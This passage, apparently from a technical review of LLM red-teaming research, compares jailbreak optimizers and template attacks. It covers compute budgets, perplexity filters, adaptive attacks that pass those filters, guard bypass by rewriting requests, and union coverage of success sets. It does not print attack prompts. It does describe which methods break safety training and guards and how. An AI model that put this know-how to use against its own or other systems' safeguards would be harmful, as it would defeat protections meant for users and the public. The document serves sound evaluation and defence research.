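With 7 billion parameters and 25 tokens (the suffix and the target), a forward pass costs $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs, so the budget covers about 290,000 of them. GCG with 512 candidates per step would get about 550 steps, slightly more than in its original setting. A relaxed search that computes one gradient and checks one rounded suffix per step would get about 70,000. (The chat formatting adds tokens, so the true numbers are somewhat lower.)

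The table shows mean losses on targets that the researchers kept out of all tuning.

| Model | GCG | PGD | ADC | GBDA | PEZ | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.62 | 7.12 | 8.62 | 11.17 | 11.98 | 12.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.54 | 6.63 | 12.15 | 10.86 | 9.82 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 6.04 | 4.25 | 13.36 | 17.12 | 17.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 1.88 | 0.27 | 7.08 | 3.66 | 12.74 |
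| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 3.64 | 2.57 | 11.31 | 12.45 | 9.62 |
| Average | 4.43 | 4.44 | 4.47 | 11.01 | 11.21 | 12.33 |

GCG swaps real tokens, while PGD and ADC optimize mixtures of tokens, but all three perform almost equally well on average. GBDA and PEZ also use gradients on a continuous relaxation of the prompt, but they perform far worse. Whether a method uses a relaxation therefore predicts very little about how well it performs.

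The reported losses appear to be averages per target token, although the paper's formula adds up the losses of all ten. A model that spread its probability evenly over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.4 per token, or 104 for the whole target, and no method in the benchmark scores above 25. If so, GCG's average of 4.43 means that a typical target token gets a probability of about 1%, far too low for the model to produce the target. On Llama 2, random search does only slightly better than an even spread, and GBDA and PEZ do worse. Only one result in the table comes close to solving the task, ADC's 0.27 on Gemma 2 2B, where a typical target token gets a probability of about 76%.

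The benchmark mostly ranks methods by how much progress they made before running out of budget. The ranking is still useful for comparing search rules, but it might change with a budget large enough for several methods to succeed.

### Different winners on different models

GCG has the lowest average of the three leading methods in the table, although it comes second on all five models. PGD beats it on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2, and ADC beats it on both Gemma models and Llama 3. An evaluator who tested only Gemma 2 would rank ADC far ahead of the other methods, but on Qwen 2.5 it ranks behind both GCG and PGD.

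Other methods vary even more across models. ARCA, a discrete search from 2023, beats GCG on both Gemma models, with losses of 3.75 and 1.28, but trails it by more than four points on the other three models. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. ADC leads GCG by about one point on Llama 3, for example, but its loss there has a standard deviation of 2.2 across targets.

The budget also helps explain why most gradient-based methods have their lowest losses on Gemma 2. The same number of FLOPs allows about three and a half times as many forward passes on a 2-billion-parameter model as on a 7-billion-parameter one. But this can't explain why ADC overtakes GCG on Llama 3, the largest model in the set.

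Comparing methods at their default settings may also be unfair, because some authors tune their methods more carefully than others. *Claudini* automatically searched the settings of 25 methods, with 100 trials for each, all on Qwen 2.5. It then tested the most promising configurations on all five models.

| Model | GCG, default | GCG, tuned | ADC, default | ADC, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 8.62 | 5.24 |
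| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 6.63 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 4.25 | 7.02 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.57 | 5.74 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.26 | 4.47 | 6.03 |

Tuning on Qwen 2.5 helped GCG on every model. It helped ADC on Qwen 2.5 but hurt it on the other four. This is probably because ADC's learning rate has to suit the size of a model's gradients, whereas GCG's main settings are counts of candidates, which mean much the same on any model. GCG is therefore safer than ADC for someone who can tune on only one model.

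That doesn't make ADC the weaker idea, because the best attacks that AI agents designed for this benchmark were developed from it. Two of them reached an average loss of 1.85, well below every published method. Developing a method further can therefore change its loss much more than the choice between GCG, PGD and ADC does. However, one of the two, version 82, scored 0.27 on Qwen 2.5 but 4.49 on Llama 2, which is slightly worse than plain GCG with default settings.

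### Why random search can come near the bottom or at the top

GPT-5.5 achieved the lowest loss on Qwen 2.5 by using the repetition solution, putting the target itself into the starting suffix. This gave a mean loss of 0.04 on new targets, compared with 0.24 for the best attack without the shortcut. The researchers left this attack out of the main comparison because they wanted to study search rules. Comparisons of complete attacks usually include such advantages.

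Random search ranked very differently in two studies. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested five attacks on ten open models, using 300 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Random search had the highest success rate on every model, averaging 89%, compared with 28% for GCG, 22% for AutoDAN, 13% for PAIR and 10% for BEAST. In *Claudini*, 26 of the 33 untuned attacks had lower average losses than random search, where lower is better.

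The two studies ran very different versions of the attack:

| | *Claudini* | Boreiko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text around the suffix | Chat formatting only | A hand-written template |
| Starting suffix | No prepared suffix | A suffix prepared in advance |
| Objective | Loss on all ten random tokens | Probability of the first token of a compliant reply |
| Suffix length | 15 tokens | 25 tokens |
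| Random search | Mean loss of 12.33 | ASR of 89% |
| GCG | Mean loss of 4.43 | ASR of 28% |

When a template has already pushed the model toward one common word, a random search may need to find only a few helpful changes. GCG had no template in the HarmBench comparison, so it could influence the model only through 20 freely chosen tokens after the request.

The search itself often seems to have contributed little. On Vicuna 13B, random search used the same small set of token pairs for nearly all requests, which Boreiko and colleagues interpret as success without much exploration. One successful run they show for Llama 2 7B took about $10^{14}$ FLOPs, a thousandth of the budget for a single run in the token-forcing benchmark.

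Hand-written templates can also work without search. In tests by He and colleagues, a single template that presents the request as a coding task succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B on the first call. PAIR and Best-of-N had still not reached that rate after ten calls.

Random search as a search rule doesn't deserve credit for the whole 89%, then, but the two studies can't show how much of it comes from the template, the starting suffix or the easier objective. The missing experiment would run GCG with the same template, starting suffix and first-token objective, and run random search on HarmBench requests without them.

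The easy objective can also be met without a successful attack. On Gemma 7B, random search soon made the first word very likely, but the model often refused right after it, and the attack succeeded on only 46% of requests. Boreiko and colleagues saw this pattern only when they put a safety instruction in the system prompt.

### Readable attacks lose their advantage when others adapt

AutoDAN and PAIR produce readable text, so one could argue that comparing them with GCG on success alone is unfair. A developer can block gibberish with a cheap filter. Boreiko and colleagues tested this argument by building one from a collection of about a trillion tokens. Their filter looks at how often each token follows the one before it. For a window of eight tokens $w_1, \dots, w_8$ it computes the perplexity

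$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7},$$

and it rejects a prompt if any window scores above 38,276. About 99.9% of ordinary text stays below that threshold. This is a lenient rule. If every token in a window were as unlikely as a random draw from 32,000 tokens, the perplexity would be 32,000 and the prompt would pass. Unmodified GCG and random search still fail it, because they use many pairs of tokens that almost never occur together.

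| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints 9% as GCG's average against the filter, but the ten results behind it average 0.9%.)

When adapted to consider only candidates that pass the filter, random search and GCG recovered most of their success and stayed ahead of the attacks that aim for readable text. An evaluator who tested only the unadapted versions would have drawn the opposite conclusion about which attack is strongest. A stricter filter reduces attack success further, but it also rejects more ordinary text. With a threshold that passes 95% of windows of natural text, adapted random search reached a success rate of around 25% at most on Llama 2 7B.

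### Is prompting cheaper than token search?

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that discrete optimization clearly outperforms attacks that rely on language models. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*. They compared optimization-based attacks, self-refining prompts, sampling and genetic search on a common FLOPs scale, and found that prompting tends to use computation most efficiently. They also report that prompt-based updates improve the prompt more effectively than optimization-based updates starting from the same state. If so, prompting's advantage doesn't come only from using less computation per step.

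Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between efficiency and final success. Wang and colleagues fit a saturating exponential to each attack's results. In its simplest form, such a curve is

$$s(C) = a\,(1 - e^{-C/C_0}),$$

where $C$ is the computation spent, $a$ is the level at which success flattens out, and $C_0$ sets how quickly it gets there. Suppose a prompting attack has $a = 60\%$ and $C_0 = 1$, and a token search has $a = 90\%$ and $C_0 = 10$. After 2 units of computation, the prompting attack has reached 52% and the token search 16%. After 30 units, the figures are 60% and 86%. The prompting attack is more efficient, the token search is stronger in the end, and two studies that report different parts of these curves will seem to contradict each other.

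The conclusion about discrete optimization also depends heavily on random search and its template. Without random search, the evidence is mainly GCG's lead over AutoDAN and PAIR. GCG's lead over AutoDAN comes entirely from the two Llama 2 models, where GCG succeeded on 36% and 28% of requests and AutoDAN on almost none. On the other eight models, both attacks averaged about 28%.

GCG's lead over PAIR is broader, but other researchers found the reverse. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared GCG, PAIR and a set of eight fixed templates using *risk–compute curves*. Each curve plots the share of requests broken against the average computation per request, with one point for each limit on the number of steps. Computation after a request's first success is not counted. On Qwen 2.5 7B, breaking half of the requests took 400 trillion FLOPs per request with GCG,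 39 trillion with PAIR and 23 trillion with the templates.

The gap follows largely from the cost of a GCG step, which they estimate as

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128 + 3)\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J.$$

Here $N_M$ and $N_J$ are the sizes of the target and the judge, $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request and suffix, $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the reply, and $L_J$ is the length of the judge's input. GCG tests 128 candidates at each step and computes a gradient, which counts as three more passes. PAIR replaces these with one pass through an attacker model, and the templates need none of these passes.

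The settings differ so much between the two studies that neither result refutes the other:

| | Boreiko and colleagues | Ehghaghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GCG's search | Up to 500 steps with 512 candidates | Up to 10 steps with 128 candidates |
| PAIR's attacker | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| PAIR's attempts | 20 streams of up to 3 prompts | Up to 10 prompts in one stream |
| Judge | Classifier based on Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B with instructions |
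| GCG's ASR | 28% on average | 73% on Qwen 2.5 7B |
| PAIR's ASR | 13% on average | 97% on Qwen 2.5 7B |

GCG had a two-hundredth as many candidates in the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues as in those by Boreiko and colleagues, yet its success rate was more than twice as high. Something other than the search must have made success much easier. The choice of target models is one possible explanation. The system prompt is another, because Boreiko and colleagues gave every model Llama 2's safety instructions. The judge could also matter, because Ehghaghi and colleagues had it check a reply after every step, which gave each request up to ten chances of a false positive.

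When requests are that easy to break, a method that uses 131 passes on its first step will look inefficient. The comparison shows that GCG is a poor choice for finding easy failures, but it provides little evidence about requests that withstand ten attempts, since GCG stopped after ten steps.

GCG succeeded on 36% of requests to Llama 2 7B, a harder target, compared with only 4% for PAIR. But the target's difficulty can't fully explain the gap, because GCG also beat PAIR by 70% to 19% on Vicuna 13B, which was an easy target for several attacks. The model that wrote PAIR's prompts may have been too weak, since Panfilov and colleagues found that PAIR's success depends strongly on that model.

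*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) also suggests that the ranking of optimizers depends on the target. Using 100 requests, Menon and Cheng ran GCG for 250 steps, PAIR for 20, and a persuasion template for one.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | One persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 54% | 17% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 31% | 25% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53% | 60% | 61% |

Each attack had one run per request, so the seven- and eight-point differences on Zephyr could easily be chance, but the 37-point gap on Vicuna could not. PAIR hardly did better than the single persuasive prompt on any of the three models, despite having 20 steps to improve.

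### Calls or computation?

The comparison depends largely on whether the evaluator counts computation or prompts sent to the target. For a 7-billion-parameter target, the formula above gives about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs for GCG with 250 steps of 512 candidates, at 100 tokens each. It gives about $10^{15}$ for PAIR with 20 attempts, assuming 300-token replies, a 7-billion-parameter attacker that handles 1,000 tokens per attempt, and an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads 2,000. GCG therefore uses about 180 times as much computation. But an attacker who runs GCG on a private copy of the model can send the real target a single prompt, while PAIR has to send 20.

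He and colleagues argue for counting calls to the target when the attack is black-box. Companies don't publish the size of their models, so outsiders can't calculate the FLOPs. Calls are easy to count, and unlike computation on the attacker's own machine, they expose the attacker to rate limits and abuse detection. Two attacks with equal FLOPs can differ greatly in this exposure.

In one comparison, 11 black-box attacks each had up to 100 calls per request. TAP led Best-of-N early on Llama 3.1 8B but was slightly behind by the end. On GPT-4o, TAP was still far ahead after 100 calls, at 85.0% to 54.5%.

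| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Average over five models | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | 95.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% | At most 8 |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |

CodeAttack tries eight hand-written templates in order and does no other search. ReNeLLM uses a language model to reword the request, then places it inside a prepared scenario such as a coding task. Both get most of their strength from material people wrote in advance, and both beat PAIR and TAP, which generate their prompts during the attack.

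Best-of-N uses no attacking model, yet on average it beat every LLM-driven attack except ReNeLLM. Its lead may be inflated, because it makes many attempts and each one is another chance for the judge to wrongly record a success. The LLM-driven attacks also used a fairly weak attacker, Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers repeated the tests with a second attacker of similar size, so the results don't show how these attacks would do with a much stronger model.

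ReNeLLM's average of 3.9 calls to the target leaves out the work done before each call. A filter checks whether the reworded request is still harmful, and if it isn't, the attacking model tries again, up to ten times. For this reason, He and colleagues counted calls to the attacking model separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR and Rainbow Teaming needed more calls to the target than ReNeLLM but far fewer to the attacker. No LLM-driven attack needed the fewest calls to both models at every level of success.

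A single score that combines success and cost can hide these differences. Menon and Cheng subtract a penalty from each success,

$$Z = \max\left\{0,\; S - 0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2\right\},$$

where $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $K$ is the number of additional steps the attack used, and $N$ is the maximum allowed. Since the formula divides by the limit, an attack that uses all of 20 steps pays the same penalty as one that uses all of 250. PAIR's scores fell by exactly a fifth on all three models, so every success evidently paid the full penalty, whenever it occurred. For GCG, $K$ marks the step with the lowest loss, and the hundreds of candidates tested at each step don't count. The score can compare runs of one attack, but it can't show whether GCG or PAIR is cheaper.

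Neither calls nor FLOPs include the work of writing a template. Boreiko and colleagues note that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack that uses no compute. They argue that such shortcuts have limited value because developers can patch known templates in newer models. Developers may well do so, but the coding templates still worked on most of the models that He and colleagues tested about two years after the templates were published. Evaluators can report template attacks separately so that readers don't mistake their success for the success of a search.

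The right unit for measuring an optimizer's budget depends on how attackers can access the model. If outsiders can reach it only through an API, calls are the better measure because they limit the attacker more than computation does. FLOPs or hours of computer time are better for an open-weight model, since anyone can run millions of forward passes on it unobserved.

### Do larger models resist some searches more than others?

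Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to see whether larger models are harder to break. They report that the computation needed to succeed on half of the requests rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates from the smallest model to the largest. The table gives this computation in trillions of FLOPs, with the ASR after ten steps in brackets.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
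|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 (99%) | 173.7 (81%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| PAIR | 15.5 (99%) | 33.9 (97%) | 38.9 (97%) |
| Templates | 8.2 (99%) | 13.4 (98%) | 22.8 (94%) |

The growth in computation exaggerates the contrast. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so GCG would need up to 15 times as much computation to run the same number of steps on it. The total for a template attack includes the judge, which stays the same size whatever the target, so it rises less steeply. The absolute figures are also doubtful. According to the paper, the judge reads at least 1,800 tokens per call, which would take 29 trillion FLOPs by the paper's own formula, more than any total in the template row.

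The success rates don't have these problems, and they support the same conclusion. GCG's success rate fell 26 percentage points between the smallest and largest models, while the rate for templates fell five and PAIR's fell two. Because GCG ran for only ten steps, it isn't clear whether larger models resist gradient search or just slow it down.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) found that, on classification tasks, larger models aren't consistently more robust without explicit safety training. Safety training can change which attack succeeds most often, even when model size stays fixed. On the ordinary 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, Ehghaghi and colleagues measured success rates of 98% for PAIR, 86% for templates and 36% for GCG. On a version with extra safety training, templates succeeded most often, at 83%, while PAIR fell to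 75% and GCG rose to 67%. They suggest that the extra training used attacks in natural language, which GCG's suffixes don't resemble. That could explain why the training didn't protect against GCG, but not why GCG's success rate nearly doubled.

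## Do different optimizers break different requests?

On the safety-trained version of Qwen 3, templates broke 83% of requests, PAIR 75% and GCG 67%. An evaluator who ran only the templates could have missed successful attacks on anywhere from 0% to 17% of the requests, depending on how much the three sets of broken requests overlap.

### Measuring overlap

Let $S_a$ be the success set of attack $a$ on $n$ requests, so that its ASR is $|S_a|/n$. For a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, the union coverage and the sole-breaker rate are

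$$U = \frac{1}{n}\Big|\bigcup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} S_a\Big|, \qquad \mathrm{sole}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\Big|S_a \setminus \bigcup_{b \neq a} S_b\Big|.$$

The sole-breaker rate of attack $a$ is the share of requests that only $a$ breaks, so removing $a$ would lower union coverage by that amount. Union scoring goes back at least to *Jailbroken* (2023), which counted a success if any of 28 attacks worked, to simulate an attacker who picks the best method for each request.

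The overlap of two attacks is $|S_A \cap S_B|$. To judge whether an overlap is large, one can compare it with what chance would produce if the two attacks succeeded independently. With success rates $r_A$ and $r_B$, the correlation between their results is

$$\phi = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|/n - r_A r_B}{\sqrt{r_A(1-r_A)\,r_B(1-r_B)}},$$

which is 0 for independent attacks and 1 for identical success sets.

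Suppose attack A breaks 60 of 100 requests and attack B breaks 50, with 45 in common. An evaluator then runs A again with a new random seed. The second run also breaks 60 requests, including 52 that the first run broke.

| Pair | In common | Union | Union if independent | $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 45 | 65 | 80 | 0.61 |
| A and a rerun of A | 52 | 68 | 84 | 0.67 |

B breaks five requests that A missed, but rerunning A breaks eight, so B adds less than a second run of A. The correlation $\phi$ gives the opposite impression because it is slightly lower between A and B than between A and its rerun. B's failures on 15 requests that A breaks lower $\phi$ but don't affect how much B adds to A.

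### Why attacks overlap

Two attacks can break many of the same requests just because some requests are easier to break than others. Suppose any attack has a 90% chance of breaking each of 50 easy requests and a 10% chance of breaking each of 50 hard ones. Two attacks that succeed independently on each request will each break about 50. They will have about 41 in common, compared with the 25 we would expect from their overall success rates alone. Together they will break about 59 different requests instead of 75, and $\phi$ is 0.64.

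In general, if the attacks break request $i$ with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, and independently of each other once the request is fixed, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|S_A \cap S_B|}{n} = \bar{p}\,\bar{q} + \mathrm{Cov}(p_i, q_i).$$

The covariance is positive whenever requests that are easy for one attack tend to be easy for the other, which can happen even if the attacks exploit different weaknesses. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that they exploit the same one. A small overlap is also weak evidence that the weaknesses differ, because two runs can succeed on different requests by chance when most requests have a moderate probability of success.

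A seed control deals with both problems. The evaluator reruns attack A with new random seeds and the same budget, then checks whether attack B breaks more of the requests A first missed than the rerun does. Variation in difficulty and luck also affect the rerun, so any clear difference must have another cause. The control also accounts for the judge's false positives, since reruns of one attack accumulate about as many as the same number of different attacks.

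Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used such a control in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of whether safeguards around a model fail together. They ran an evolutionary attack three times on each of 100 requests to Vicuna 7B, with no safeguard in place. Results from the three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56. Two sets of verdicts on identical replies had an average correlation of 0.93, so most of the disagreement between runs came from the search rather than the judging.

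One rerun may not be enough. On Llama 2, where the attack broke only about 15 requests per run, the three correlations were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that their third run overturned a clear conclusion about the safeguards that the first two had supported. A single rerun also can't show whether B breaks requests that A never would. If A breaks a request 20% of the time, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of breaking it at least once, but if A's chance is zero, no number of runs will break it.

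The number of attempts matters as much as the number of runs. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 and sampled one reply to each, their rubric judge found no successes. With 100 replies per request, it counted half of the requests as broken, although some replies were incoherent or irrelevant.

Repeated attempts must also differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compares randomly altered requests with a fixed coding template, at 100 draws each. At first, the target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed and the template produced the same prompt every time, so its 100 draws were almost one draw repeated 100 times. The researchers then reran everything at temperature 1. They recommend checking for repetition by dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of draws. This ratio was at least 0.97 in the main tests after the change.

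The same paper shows how to get a control for any smaller budget from stored draws. If $k$ of $M$ draws succeeded on a request, the chance that a random selection of $N$ draws contains a success is

$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}.$$

If 10 of 100 draws succeed on a request, a random five of them would include at least one success 42% of the time. Averaging this probability over requests gives the coverage that an attack using five different templates would have to beat.

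Another reason to run a token search several times is that the suffixes it finds can vary in strength. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines 1,200 suffixes that GCG, at its default settings, produced against Gemma 2 2B. Each run optimized a suffix for a single request, but when the researchers tried the suffixes on 741 requests, some were stronger than others. The runs differed in training request as well as seed, so the seed alone may not explain the variation. Still, the results show that a comparison based on one GCG suffix depends partly on which suffix is used.

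### Unions of templates and encodings

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* for publishing union coverage beside the best ASR. They ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests with each of its three instruction templates, which tell the attacking model to use role play, logical appeals or claims of authority. The table shows the results for one and three rounds of revision.

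| Target | Rounds | Role play | Logic | Authority | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 19% | 17% | 24% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 53% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 28% | 31% | 35% | 66% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3 | 61% | 64% | 75% | 93% |

After three rounds on Mistral, the three templates together broke 88% of requests, while the best single template, authority, broke 69%. Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates are complementary. But the combined result had three times as many attempts as any one template, and the study has no reruns. Three runs of the authority template would reach 97% if their successes were independent, and would stay at 69% if every run broke the same requests. Real reruns would fall somewhere between, so they might match or beat 88%.

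The table does allow one comparison with equal attempts, since one template with three rounds and three templates with one round each both use three prompts per request. The single template broke 69% of requests on Mistral and 75% on Qwen, while the three templates together broke 48% and 66%. With three prompts per request, revising the prompt worked better than varying the template.

Maple and colleagues also tested 36 variants of an attack that teaches the target a private alphabet and then writes the request in it. On Mistral, the best variant broke 81% of requests, the average variant broke 16%, and all 36 together broke 100%. But by the paper's definition of its settings, the best variant changes none of the 26 letters, so the request arrives in plain text. Six variants, including this one, leave the alphabet unchanged and differ only in the number of examples shown to the model. Together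 they broke 95% of requests, and the 30 variants that do use a new alphabet added only the last 5 percentage points. Most of the gain over the best variant therefore came from repeating nearly the same attack.

In *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, Huang (2024) asked whether different encodings exploit one weakness or several, and tried 20 ways of transforming text, such as ciphers, Morse code and reversed words, on HarmBench's 320 test requests. On every Claude and GPT-4o model tested, the number of requests broken by at least one transformation was well above the number broken by the best single transformation. Huang takes this as evidence that new transformations often exploit different vulnerabilities.

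A second experiment in the same paper weakens that reading. Instead of using the 20 chosen transformations, Huang drew 25 random chains of transformations for each request. These broke between 83.8% and 91.2% of requests, depending on the model, about as many as the ensemble did. The number of different attempts may therefore matter more than which transformations they use. Huang ran the targets at temperature 0, so sending one transformation 20 times would have given nearly the same reply each time and couldn't have served as a control.

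Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed breakdown of a union in *Blind, Not Weak*. They ran 11 encoding attacks on 100 HarmBench requests against two models that accept images. Five attacks encode the request as text, such as formal logic or code, and six put it into an image. A guard, a separate classifier, screened each request before it reached the target. Against the best of five guards, the union was 66% for one target and 82% for the other, while the average attack succeeded on 17% to 20% of requests.

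Zhang and colleagues then added a step that transcribes images and restates encoded requests in plain language before the guard reads them. With this step, no single attack covered more than 63% to 71% of the union, and the union depended on four to six of the 11 attacks. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, was the only attack to break 18% to 27% of requests. An attack that scatters the request across an image was the only one to break 6% to 13%, and no other attack exceeded 6%.

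Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole experiment twice, and union coverage moved by up to 10 points between runs. CodeAttack's contribution is clearly larger than that and appeared with all five guards, but the smallest contributions could be due to chance. At least one attack was also weaker than it should have been, for a reason unrelated to the target. The model that translated requests into classical Chinese refused to translate 26 of the 100, so the target never received those attacks and the requests are missing from the attack's success set.

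None of these studies varies the optimizer much. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies 30 attacks along two independent dimensions, search strategy (how an attack generates and selects prompts) and carrier (how it packages the request). In these terms, Maple and colleagues changed the carrier and kept PAIR's search rule. Huang's transformations and most of the 11 encodings produce one prompt per request without searching against the target. The results show that an evaluation with a single template or encoding can miss many breakable requests, but they don't show that an evaluation needs more than one optimizer.

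### An evolutionary search against an LLM-driven one

Alotaibi and Ahmed come much closer to comparing optimizers request by request, although they were studying safeguards. They ran their evolutionary attack and an LLM-driven attacker three times each on the same 100 requests. Both used the probability of a compliant opening as their objective. The evolutionary attack places framing sentences before the request and recombines them over 30 generations, while the LLM-driven attacker rewrites its prompt based on the target's reply. The table counts attempts out of 300 on Vicuna, first with no safeguard and then behind an 8-billion-parameter guard.

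| Setting | Both | Evolutionary only | LLM-driven only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 61 | 161 | 6 | 72 |
| Guard | 3 | 6 | 55 | 236 |

Without a safeguard, the LLM-driven attacker added six successes in 300 requests, or two per 100. The evolutionary attack broke 74% of requests with an average correlation of 0.62 between runs, which implies that a rerun would add about seven per 100. Rerunning it would therefore have added more successes than using the other optimizer, as in the example with attacks A and B. Some of the six extra successes may also be due to inconsistent grading, since between 1% and 8% of verdicts changed when the judge assessed identical replies again.

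The evolutionary attack evaluated a median of 720 candidates per request, compared with 24 for the LLM-driven attacker. With as many attempts, the LLM-driven attacker might have broken many more of the requests that the evolutionary attack missed.

Without a safeguard, the correlation ($\phi$) between the two attacks was about 0.21, which is only weak evidence that they favor different requests. One attack broke 74% of requests and the other 22%, and with rates that far apart, $\phi$ can't exceed about 0.32 even if the stronger attack breaks every request the weaker one does. The LLM-driven attacker, the less consistent of the two, also had an average correlation of only 0.30 with its own reruns, ranging from 0.18 to 0.40, so the two optimizers disagreed about as much as two of its runs did.

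With the guard in place, the LLM-driven attacker added 55 successes, or 18 requests per 100. Rerunning the evolutionary attack could have added only about three, because a full run broke only about three. A larger budget can't explain the result either, because the LLM-driven attacker had the smaller budget. This is strong evidence that the two attacks break different requests when a guard is present.

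It is less clear whether the optimizer caused the difference. The evolutionary attack could choose only from a fixed pool of 30 framing sentences and always left the request unchanged. The guard blocked 98% of the unmodified requests, so every evolutionary prompt contained text that the guard was very likely to recognize. The LLM-driven attacker could rewrite the request into something that looked harmless. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe the proposal mechanism as the only difference between the attacks, but that mechanism also determined which prompts each search could reach. An evolutionary attack whose mutations reword the request might also get past the guard. Isolating the optimizer's effect would require giving both attacks the same rewriting model and changing only how they select and reuse earlier prompts.

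The difficulty of the requests explains much of the overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a model in which each request has the same difficulty for every safeguard. Differences between requests accounted for 69% of the variance in success for the evolutionary attack and 39% for the LLM-driven one. The LLM-driven attack's success therefore depended less on the request and more on other factors, including luck, which fits its lower agreement between runs.

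### What overall success rates can rule out

Large test suites usually publish one success rate for each attack and model. Those rates limit how much one attack can add to another, because the union of two attacks must satisfy

$$\max(r_A, r_B) \;\le\; U \;\le\; \min(1,\; r_A + r_B).$$

The limits on how many requests both attacks break are tight when one attack breaks almost every request or almost none. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested PAIR and the evolutionary attack GPTFuzzer on 20 models under common settings. On DeepSeek R1, GPTFuzzer broke 97.0% of requests and PAIR 82.5%, so PAIR could add at most three percentage points. On MiniMax-M2, GPTFuzzer broke 19.0% and PAIR 90.0%. PAIR therefore succeeded where GPTFuzzer failed on at least 71% of all requests, far more than a rerun of GPTFuzzer could plausibly add.

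The MiniMax-M2 result shows that two well-known attacks can succeed on very different sets of requests, but again the optimizer may not be the cause. GPTFuzzer starts from templates that people posted online, and several other template attacks failed completely against MiniMax-M2. The model's developer may have trained it to refuse familiar templates, which would hinder any search that starts from them.

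Breaking the rates down by group gives a little more detail. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, according to where the requests came from. On Vicuna, all four attacks succeeded less often on the requests written for the benchmark than on those from AdvBench, though the difference for GCG was small:

| Attack | Written for the benchmark | From AdvBench |
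|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 58% | 83% |
| Hand-written template | 84% | 100% |
| Template with random search | 82% | 100% |
| GCG | 80% | 83% |

Difficulty thus seems to be partly shared between attacks, though GCG may be an exception. The groups are small, and group averages can't show which requests two attacks both broke. Success also varies between harm categories, but those averages have the same limitation. On Llama 2, random search broke every AdvBench request, so GCG couldn't have broken any that random search missed. GCG broke at most 4% of the requests in the other groups.

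The data for a better comparison often exists already. OpenRT logs the prompts and replies of each attack, and Jailbreak Foundry saves a record for each request. Maple and colleagues point out that computing overlaps and unions from such records takes no further calls to the target. A seed control, however, does require new runs. The unions could also help evaluators choose which attacks to run.

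### Varied prompts don't imply varied failures

Some evaluations measure the diversity of an attack's prompts instead of comparing success sets. Wang and colleagues convert each successful prompt into an embedding $e_i$ and average the distances between all pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}\right),$$

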